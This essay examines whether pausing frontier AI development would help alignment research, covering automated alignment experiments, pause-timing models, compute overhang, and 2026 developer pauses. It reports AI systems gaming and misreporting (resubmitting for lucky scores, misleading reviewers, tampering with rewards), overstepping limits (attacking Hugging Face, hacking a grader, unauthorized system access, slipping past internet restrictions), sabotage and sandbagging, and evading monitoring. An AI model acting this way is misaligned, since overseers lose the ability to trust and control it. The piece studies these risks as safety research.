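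For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated adversarial conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the AI researchers off with a human idea made no difference to their results.

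The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI researchers' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favors lucky results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour in usage fees, while the team paid the humans $150 an hour.

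The experiment is good evidence that AI researchers work fast, but it also suggests that on some problems they soon stop benefiting from extra time. Each search ended after 48 hours or when scores stopped improving. A pause of a few weeks might be plenty for failures with good benchmarks and half-hour training runs. Harder failures may take longer to study, since some may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see them reliably. Five AI researchers working in parallel can get through 150 half-hour runs in 15 hours, but they would need 60 days if each run took two days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI systems to forecast which experiments are worth running.

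Good benchmarks also take work to build. When the AI researchers optimized for a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalize, so they needed several good tests for each failure. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark. Building realistic tests for such failures is one use for a pause, and Chen and colleagues propose automating part of this work by turning a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation.

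In an early trial on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The team also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

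### Results that nobody can check

Benchmarks make these results easy to check, but much alignment research can't be checked this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. Many of the tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system.

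If that happens, extra time could be harmful. Another year of automated research would produce more persuasive evidence for a wrong conclusion, and a regulator relying on it might approve a step that it would otherwise have stopped. The speed-up formula leaves out this risk because it counts work done whether or not the work is correct.

Carlsmith separates kinds of research by how people check them. In some work, researchers try to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model deceives users. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which experts interpret experiments, make predictions and test them. Conceptual research, such as working out new threat models or judging an overall safety strategy, has no numbers or experiments to settle disputes, so people can only think and argue about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, given how well humans have evaluated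 ordinary science in the past, and much less sure about conceptual research.

He adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to work on similar evaluation problems, because they need to solve them before they can automate capabilities research, biology or business strategy. But he cautions that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive only after AI research has accelerated so much that little time remains for alignment.

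His main proposal is to automate the checkable research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. Carlsmith describes several experiments that AI researchers could run in large numbers:

- Two AI systems debate a question with a known answer, one arguing for the truth and the other against it, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer ends up believing the right one.
- Developers keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them.
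- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them can find them with AI help.
- AI systems forecast events that happened after their training data ends, so that people can compare the forecasts with what occurred.

AI researchers could also test how models behave across a huge range of situations and look for patterns in how training on easy tasks carries over to harder ones. These experiments are a good use of a delay because they address the bottleneck. In the speed-up example, reliable ways of checking research would shrink the slow share by letting people supervise more work in the same time.

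It is uncertain whether the lessons would carry over to questions with no known answer. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy and futurism, where people agree less about what is true. He also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, spent ten years unable to settle whether he or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was right, even though both were human and, by Yudkowsky's account, honest. Ten years is a long delay by the standards of current proposals. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP doesn't require major conceptual advances of this kind, but he assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence does.

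### Researchers that sabotage the work

An AI system that schemes to gain power might deliberately plant errors that are hard to notice, or hold back its best work, which researchers call sandbagging. Scientists have rarely had to check each other's work for either problem, so the good record of peer review in physics or biology offers less reassurance about research done by AI.

Carlsmith sees three ways automated alignment research could still succeed. The first AI systems good enough to do it might not scheme, especially if they resemble current models, which he thought in 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming. If they did scheme by default, developers might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, developers could use AI systems that might be scheming, but only for work that people can check thoroughly, and only after blocking other ways the systems could cause harm, such as by copying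 themselves out of the company's control. He says the prospect of relying on such systems should scare people, and that the first response should be to look for another plan, such as restraint.

Events since then have made his first route look less secure. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to hack into the system that graded them. An agent can cheat on a test without scheming, by which Carlsmith means having long-term plans to take power. But if an AI doing alignment research attacks its grader, it is a poor source of evidence about alignment, whatever its motives.

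Milder cheating also occurred in the Anthropic experiment. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to review 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the AI researcher resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported result, but the 2.4 percent rate includes only cheating that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with scores or select favorable runs.

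Delay improves safety only if developers can rule out sabotage or check the AI systems' work well enough to catch it. Otherwise, a longer pause gives a scheming system more time to mislead its developers and attempt other kinds of harm.

### Does a lag get locked in?

Alignment research might already be behind capabilities research when AI systems take over most research. One worry is that it would then never catch up, because capabilities research would speed up at least as much.

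Suppose alignment is 12 months of work behind capabilities, and AI labor makes capabilities research 10 times faster and alignment research 4.8 times faster. With no restraint, each calendar month brings 10 months of capabilities progress and 4.8 months of alignment work, so the gap grows by 5.2 months of work. Even if both sped up tenfold, the gap would stay at 12 months of work, and people would have only about five weeks to respond to what used to be a year of progress.

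A halt in capabilities research would close the gap quickly, however. At 4.8 times today's pace, work that took 12 months before automation would take two and a half. A six-week halt would clear about 60 percent of it. On these assumptions, the lag persists only if nobody slows down, and slowing down soon after automation would close it with little delay to capabilities research.

The lag is harder to remove if the AI systems doing the research are poorly aligned. In the process that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI systems helps align the next, so a hidden flaw could carry over from one generation to another. More time wouldn't help if the systems using it to catch up had the same flaw. Carlsmith's partial answer is that people can use an alignment MVP without handing everything over to it. They can keep evaluating its work while the research continues and step in when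 they find a problem. He also expects an alignment MVP to be much easier to align than a superintelligence, so people may not need to solve the whole problem before they get useful help.

But he recognizes the risk of circularity, because an alignment MVP can't help build the first alignment MVP. If building the first one takes more conceptual research than humans can do themselves, the extra help would have to come from weaker AI systems whose work people can check. A pause before full automation would then be more valuable than one afterwards.

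## Does alignment research stall when the frontier stops?

A pause before full automation would leave alignment researchers without stronger models to study or to help with their work. If most of what they learn comes from each new generation of models, stopping the frontier would stall alignment research too, and a month of delay would add little safety.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes the view that a country should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible to beat its rivals. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The paper responds to the objection that going slower gains little because alignment research would slow down as well. The objection is that researchers need strong models to study, since results from weaker ones may not carry over to models at or above human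 level, and that strong models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems, but it disbanded the team in 2024.

### Knowledge by date and knowledge by level

Their most direct reply is that racing gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less when they reach any given level of capability.

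To see how far this reply holds, suppose AI passes through four levels of capability before reaching a fifth, dangerous one. Researchers can learn up to 10 units of safety knowledge at each of the first four levels, and every three months they learn half of what remains at the current level.

| | Race (3 months a level) | Half speed (6 months a level) | Stop at level one for 15 months, then race |
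|---|---|---|---|
| Units known after 12 months | 20 | 15 | 9.4 |
| Units known on reaching level two | 5 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Units known on reaching level five | 20 | 30 | 24.7 |
| Month in which level five arrives | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The objection is right that the racers know more than anyone else after a year, and researchers who stay at level one can never learn more than 10 units. But both slower paths leave researchers better prepared for level five than racing does, which supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. How dangerous a model is depends on what its developers know when they build it, so what researchers know when they reach each level usually matters more than what they know by a given date. The date matters more if a careless rival will reach level five in month 12 whatever anyone else does.

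In the example, spreading delay over several levels also works better than one long stop. Both slower paths take 24 months, but the long stop yields about 5 units less because researchers run out of things to learn at level one. This result assumes that researchers can learn the same amount at every level and that nothing they learn at one level becomes obsolete at the next. It also ignores the danger of spending time at the higher levels.

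Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply that some dangers of AI, such as misuse or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, need laws, treaties and public deliberation, which stronger models can't speed up very much. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that alignment research can do without stronger models. They also point out that much safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities, is useful only if somebody can stop when the results are bad. A race makes stopping harder, so it makes that research less useful.

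### The 2023 debate about a pause

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes similar arguments in a 2023 debate hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether governments could achieve one, and whether it would help. The pause they had in mind would have banned new frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

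Nora Belrose, then at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that such a ban would damage alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to test it and fix its faults. Under the ban, researchers could test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose also doubted that alignment research could flourish without capabilities research, since techniques such as training on human feedback had advanced both.

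Belrose's historical evidence was the period before GPT-3 in 2020, which the essay treats as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. In Belrose's opinion, this work did very little to show how to align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

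The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pause would not take existing models away. Researchers in 2019 had no general system to study, while researchers under a 2023 pause would have kept GPT-4. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that several people had already questioned whether larger models were needed. Some newer evidence supports that doubt. The methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment carried over from small models to larger ones, so researchers can learn some things well below the frontier. Nobody knows whether such methods would also work on models with new kinds of capability, such as agents that can plan for weeks.

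However, Belrose now looks largely right about the timing. Amodei, who wants to slow down today, also thinks researchers would have learned little from slowing down in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 showed failures that GPT-4 was too weak to show. But Belrose's argument would justify continuing at every capability level, because researchers can always learn something new from a stronger model. Deciding when to stop also requires comparing what they would learn from the next model with the danger of building it.

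### The sweet spot

Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. He notes that if developers hold back the frontier for long, the safety loop can't draw on stronger AI labor either, and its feedback stalls to that extent. His answer is to choose where to hold it. He looks for a "sweet spot", a range of capability that meets two conditions:

- Frontier AI systems are capable enough to improve safety research, risk evaluation or restraint radically, provided that people can get useful work out of them.
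- The systems have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

Carlsmith thinks that if people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, there is a good case for using it when AI systems can contribute substantially to research but can't yet take power. An earlier pause would give researchers time but little AI labor to help them. Beyond this range, people would depend on AI systems choosing not to take power, which he calls the "spicy zone".

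The upper limit of the range in which a pause is most useful depends partly on human effort. Better monitoring and cybersecurity, for example, might let people safely use a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, and AI labor could help build these defenses. Safety progress can therefore widen the range, and restraint lengthens the time spent in it. This is a more specific kind of complementarity than having more time.

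Restraint matters a great deal here because developers could pass through the sweet spot very quickly. In Gan's takeoff scenario, an AI company going at full speed takes 18 months to cover the capability range, about 15 for the first half and 3 for the second. If the sweet spot were the third quarter of that range, it would last less than two months.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that people should save all their restraint for this point, since early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments practice at coordinating and time to set up inspections. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment, because racing builds momentum and the attempt to stop may fail. It may also be hard to tell when AI has entered the range.

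Some critics deny that AI systems can be capable enough to solve alignment and still be safe. They argue that a system able to solve alignment would have to surpass top experts in AI research and several other fields, which, combined with its speed and number of copies, might be enough for it to take over. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about how AI systems come to have the wrong goals, so it would notice that its own goals differ from its developers' and have a reason to rebel. The critics add that even if a narrow safe range of capability exists, companies racing for capability would overshoot it.

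Defenders of automated alignment research reply that AI doesn't have to solve the whole problem. Weaker AI systems can make human researchers faster, and people may get useful work even from a misaligned system if they watch it closely. The first systems to take over safety research would only need to pursue their developers' aims reliably on work that is hard to check, a lower standard than fully sharing human values.

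This dispute depends on how alignment research makes progress. If progress comes from many partial improvements, each making slightly stronger systems safe to use, there is probably a useful range of capability. If partial alignment gives no protection and the field needs a few genius-level breakthroughs, the critics are probably right. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' view, since Claude Opus 4.8 found effective methods for known failures and nobody thinks it could have overpowered humanity. But those failures came with benchmarks, and the critics are mainly concerned with problems that have none.

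### When should a pause start?

Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause during the 18-month takeoff. A company halts capability research, moves the freed compute to safety research, and then resumes its original path a year late.

Waiting can be better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if knowledge from early models loses value as the models change. Gan tests one case where productivity triples by the end of the takeoff, and another where knowledge from the first model loses half its value by the last. He rescales the danger in each case so that the risk without a pause is 75 percent.

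| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Points of risk removed, starting at month 0 | Points removed, starting at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

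Waiting a substantial time is worthwhile only when both assumptions hold. Even then, waiting until the right date lowers the remaining risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

By month 9.2 the frontier has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range, because most of the gains come late. If research productivity triples over the whole range, it is about 22 percent higher by then than at the start. If knowledge also fades, what researchers learn at month 9.2 keeps about 57 percent of its value to the end, compared with 50 percent for what they learn at the start. With both effects, a pause at month 9.2 gives the final model about 39 percent more useful knowledge than an equally long pause at the start.

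How much that extra knowledge helps depends on how much danger an early pause leaves. When knowledge lasts, a pause at the start removes about 89 percent of the final model's hazard, and waiting until month 9.2 raises this only to about 93 percent, even with rising productivity. When knowledge fades, waiting raises it from about 67 percent to about 79 percent. In both cases, the company loses the protection it would have had during the first nine months. Only about 6 percent of the danger falls in those months in Gan's basic scenario, but that is enough to outweigh the smaller gain from waiting when knowledge lasts.

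Starting a pause too late is much worse than starting it too early. In the basic scenario, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 16.7 if it moves research compute into safety, and after month 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual share of compute. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. At full speed, the hazard from keeping the final model in use is about 0.6 a month. That means a 45 percent chance of catastrophe during a one-month pause, compared with about 0.2 percent for the first model.

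A cap on the monthly hazard can push the pause later than the date that minimizes total risk. In the case where productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, suppose a regulator forbids any hazard above 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then satisfies the rule only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses leave the final models with too little protection to meet the cap, and later ones start after the company has exceeded it. The best permitted date removes 43.2 points of risk, less than an immediate pause would remove.

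"Immediately" here means at the start of the takeoff, not today. The takeoff in this scenario starts when AI systems fully automate software engineering, and by then they might already be strong enough for a great deal of safety work. Gan's result is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's advice to use restraint in the sweet spot, and it doesn't support a pause on models as weak as those of 2023. The result also depends on research productivity rising smoothly. If safety research suddenly became ten times as productive at some higher capability level, waiting for that level could be worth much more than 3 points.

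Bostrom assumes that safety progress is moderate before AGI exists, because researchers must work on earlier systems and guess what the real one will be like. Once AGI is available but not yet deployed, they can test it under controlled conditions, study how it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall" of very fast progress for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and eventually becomes very slow because researchers have solved the easier problems.

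In this model, the best pause often comes after AGI arrives and usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If people can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is sometimes best to speed up first and pause afterwards. The reason to hurry is again that people would die of ordinary causes during a slow approach. Without those deaths, the windfall would be a reason to pause at AGI but not to get there sooner.

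He also assumes that AGI itself poses little danger while researchers study it, although he allows that the world may become more dangerous around that time and shows that this shortens the best pause. Gan assumes that the current model's danger grows steeply with its capability, which is why late pauses do badly in his scenario. The two results differ largely because they make different assumptions about containment. A late pause could be the most valuable one if a company can keep a dangerous model contained and still learn from it, but it would come at the worst possible point if the model can sabotage the research or escape. Speeding up first is riskier still, because a race gives researchers less time with each earlier model and makes it less likely that anyone will stop at the end.

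### What happens to unused compute

Chips may keep improving and accumulating during a pause, creating a "compute overhang" that lets developers move much faster when it ends. In 2023, Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals did not cover hardware research. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. Lifting a pause all at once could then cause a sudden jump in capability, leaving little time to correct mistakes between models. The commenter who questioned the need for larger models agreed that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely.

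Gan finds that overhang can also lower the risk. He considers a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff in which safety research yields no new knowledge. The company's compute quadruples during the pause, so its AI capabilities climb faster afterward. By his formulas, the remaining climb takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about 5 months.

The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model stays in use for another year. The faster climb afterwards removes 0.201, because the company spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it adds more hazard than the faster climb removes, and the risk rises.

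This benefit depends on the assumption that step hazard rises in exact proportion to speed. If it instead rose with the square of the speed, and matched Gan's figure at the company's normal pace, the same useless pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points rather than lower it by 4.7. Right after the pause, the company climbs twice as fast as it otherwise would at that level, and near the end it climbs about 35 percent faster. This hurrying would add roughly 0.29 to the cumulative hazard.

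Both effects are small compared with the 35 points of risk that a year's pause with ordinary safety research removes in the same scenario. Whether a pause helps depends on overhang mainly when researchers learn very little from the pause. The danger could be larger than these figures if a long international halt left several years of unused compute. The AI Futures Project warns that this could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

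A company can also avoid the sudden acceleration by limiting how much of the new compute it uses for capability research. In Gan's scenario, a company that paused for a year could then follow its original path exactly a year late by using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of one half, and use the rest for safety research. This requires restraint to continue after the pause. Belrose expected governments to lift a pause quickly or haphazardly, and thought that even a gradual return would leave developers with better hardware than they would otherwise have had at that stage. Limiting the share of compute for capability research would deal with the hardware problem, but only if the limit stayed in force while rivals were catching up.

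## How do evaluations and alignment results make restraint better aimed and more believable?

A limit on capability research lasts only if people know why it applies and what would lift it. Evaluations can identify the danger, and alignment research can develop the safeguards. A company or government can promise in advance to stop work if a test shows a certain danger, and to resume once there is evidence that certain safeguards work. In this way, alignment progress makes restraint more valuable, just as delay makes alignment research more valuable.

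### Stopping on a test result

Such promises are known as if-then commitments. Early versions were vague and thinly justified, but Karnofsky (2024) defends them in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that mature research on AI risk could take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough rules and revise them as they find faults. He suggests that critics look less at rigor than at how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Leading companies' policies already include conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

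Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

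An invented example shows what a good test adds. Suppose a developer plans ten training runs. Eight are harmless, but the other two would produce models that each carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if the developer went straight ahead. Six months of safety work before a dangerous run would cut that risk to 2 percent.

| Policy | Months of delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 0 | 19% |
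| Pause before every run | 60 | 4% |
| Pause before three runs picked at random | 18 | 15% on average |
| Pause before three runs that a test flags, including both dangerous ones | 18 | 4% |
| Pause before two runs that a test flags, including only one dangerous one | 12 | 12% |

With a good test, 18 months of delay protect people as well as 60 months without one. The developer needs the test to know when to stop, but stopping reduces the risk only if alignment research makes dangerous runs safer. If the safety work cut a dangerous run's risk only from 10 percent to 9, the same well-aimed 18 months would leave the total risk at 17 percent.

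Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes" relies on the same idea. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to prepare the means of restraint now, and to use them if the evidence of danger grows.

### A standard that developers can reach

A stop rule also needs a standard that companies can meet to end the pause, because that gives them a reason to put their engineers to work on safety. Without one, a company can only wait, lobby for repeal or break the rule, and each month of lost revenue adds to the pressure to lobby against the rule or break it. This is probably why Carlsmith expects governments to be slower to adopt a ban with no plan for lifting it.

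Whether a standard can be met depends on alignment progress. In the small model introduced earlier, where risk starts at 75 percent, suppose a regulator will approve the next step once the risk falls to 5 percent. This takes about 77 months at the lower research productivity and about 38 at the higher. Since compute limits might hold for only a few years, a 38-month pause could last until approval, while a 77-month pause is much more likely to collapse first. If the regulator instead required formal proof, better research might not shorten the wait.

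Developers usually show that they have met the standard with a safety case, a type of document that safety-critical industries used long before AI developers did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and proposed that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

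Carlsmith adds that the right standard may change during the pause. If unapproved projects are catching up, requiring very low risk from the careful developer might only let a careless one take the lead. But a company that expects the regulator to relax the standard has less reason to meet it.

### What a regulator can promise

A regulator who restrains AI development may want to promise the public that the danger will stay below some level and the industry that the delay will not last too long. Gan works out when the regulator can make both promises at once. The answer depends on safety productivity, which nobody has measured in units of hazard.

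The first promise in his scenario is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of 0.0492 for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. He takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The steps are as follows:

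1. The last model of the takeoff period would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had learned anything about safety. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
2. At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a company that puts all its compute into safety research learns about 2.74 times as fast as it does with its usual 5 percent. One halving then takes about 2.9 months.
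3. All 5.8 halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months. (The rounded figures multiply to slightly less.)
4. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 months that the takeoff lasts at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the halvings take about 34 months instead of 17.2, and the company runs out of time. The break-even point is 17.2 / 30, or 0.57 of the fitted productivity. If the regulator can't rule out productivity below that, no rule it writes can guarantee both promises.

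No real plan could quite match this minimum, because a company that put all its compute into safety research would have none left for development. Gan therefore also considers a workable plan, in which the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then repeats the full-speed path a year late on an eighth of its compute and puts the rest into safety. This plan needs about one more halving than the minimum, because moving to stronger models adds step hazard, which equals the state hazard at the end of the path. The company keeps both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

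| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Months of all-out safety research needed for the 5.8 halvings | Can it make both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34 | No |
| 0.57 | 30 | No known plan works |
| 0.69 | 25 | Yes, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service |
| 1.00 | 17 | Yes, and customers lose about 4 percent |

At 0.69, customers get no service until month 30, which would be hard for any company to accept. If the regulator can rule out everything below the fitted value, the cheapest plan of this type needs only 7.5 months of learning first, and customers keep more of the compute. Evidence that alignment methods work therefore helps make the promise possible and also cuts its cost by about two thirds, which makes it easier to believe.

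If a regulator has weaker evidence and can't rule out a productivity of 0.5, it must either allow a delay of more than 16 months or raise the ceiling from 0.049 to at least 0.08. It could instead impose a fixed pause and make no promise about risk. Everyone would then know when the pause will end, but the risk at that point would depend on how productive the research turned out to be.

These thresholds depend on the scenario's assumptions. If the company keeps the same ceiling but the risk at full speed is 10 percent instead of 75, the final model needs only about two halvings, and the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to about 0.21. The scenario also assumes that early lessons still apply to later models. If half of that knowledge fades as capability rises, the learn-first plan needs a productivity above the fitted value.

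It is also unclear what evidence would let a regulator rule anything out. Chen and colleagues' experiment bears on whether knowledge lasts, but its results are benchmark scores, and nobody knows how to convert a better score on a deception benchmark into a fraction of catastrophic risk removed. The ceiling has the same problem, because outside assessors would have to estimate the hazard itself. A limit on compute is easier to enforce because inspectors only have to check how a company uses its chips.

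### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In 2026, developers paused parts of their own work because of what their models did, and their accounts show how such conditions work in practice. Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A common failure in RL is reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task.

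Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several pauses. In February, the company saw signs of reward hacking during RL on its model Mythos Preview. It went back to an earlier version of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks before continuing. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practice, for about a month because staff were producing them faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use as faulty and used them again only after they were fixed.

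The larger pause came in the summer. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built an automated monitor to detect and block dangerous actions in real time, and moved the riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation.

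The company restarted most of the RL after installing the monitor. Some high-risk environments stayed off until a person had reviewed them, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready. Setting different restart conditions for different environments kept the pause small.

Alignment research helped Anthropic decide where to apply this restraint. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in simulations, some resembling that summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated systems outside its task, tampered with its own rewards and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same security simulations.

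This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behavior, so a company has reason to stop training in them first. It is weaker evidence that this would be enough to prevent such behavior. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, and it found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic's public statements also show why outsiders need more than a company's word. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed parts of its development after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A pause that outsiders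 cannot see may still reduce risk, but rivals and regulators cannot rely on it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July OpenAI went through a small-scale cycle of restraint and alignment work. A model built for long tasks failed during a staff trial in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that when models did better on the tests built from real failures, they also behaved more safely in use. If this holds generally, developers can use each incident to make the next condition for access more accurate.

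OpenAI began the August pause because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and there was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. It moved safety and alignment work into the newly secured systems first, so that this work restarted before other research.

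OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also tested it on tasks modeled on the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets outside the assigned work. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI could therefore give a specific reason for going ahead with the release, which an unconditional pause would not have produced.

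In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month that the company would resume only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place. Outsiders would find this condition harder to check than a list of requirements, since only OpenAI can know when it is confident.

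OpenAI's separate decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an alignment test stopping a release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before pushing ahead on tasks, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model.

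Holding back the model put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic had just released a strong competing model. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a company would hold back a model that users loved but that failed a subtler test.

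### Writing the conditions down

On September 28 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for turning these ad hoc decisions into a procedure. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict, and it doubts that AI can soon match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

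The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), describes how the procedure should work:

- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
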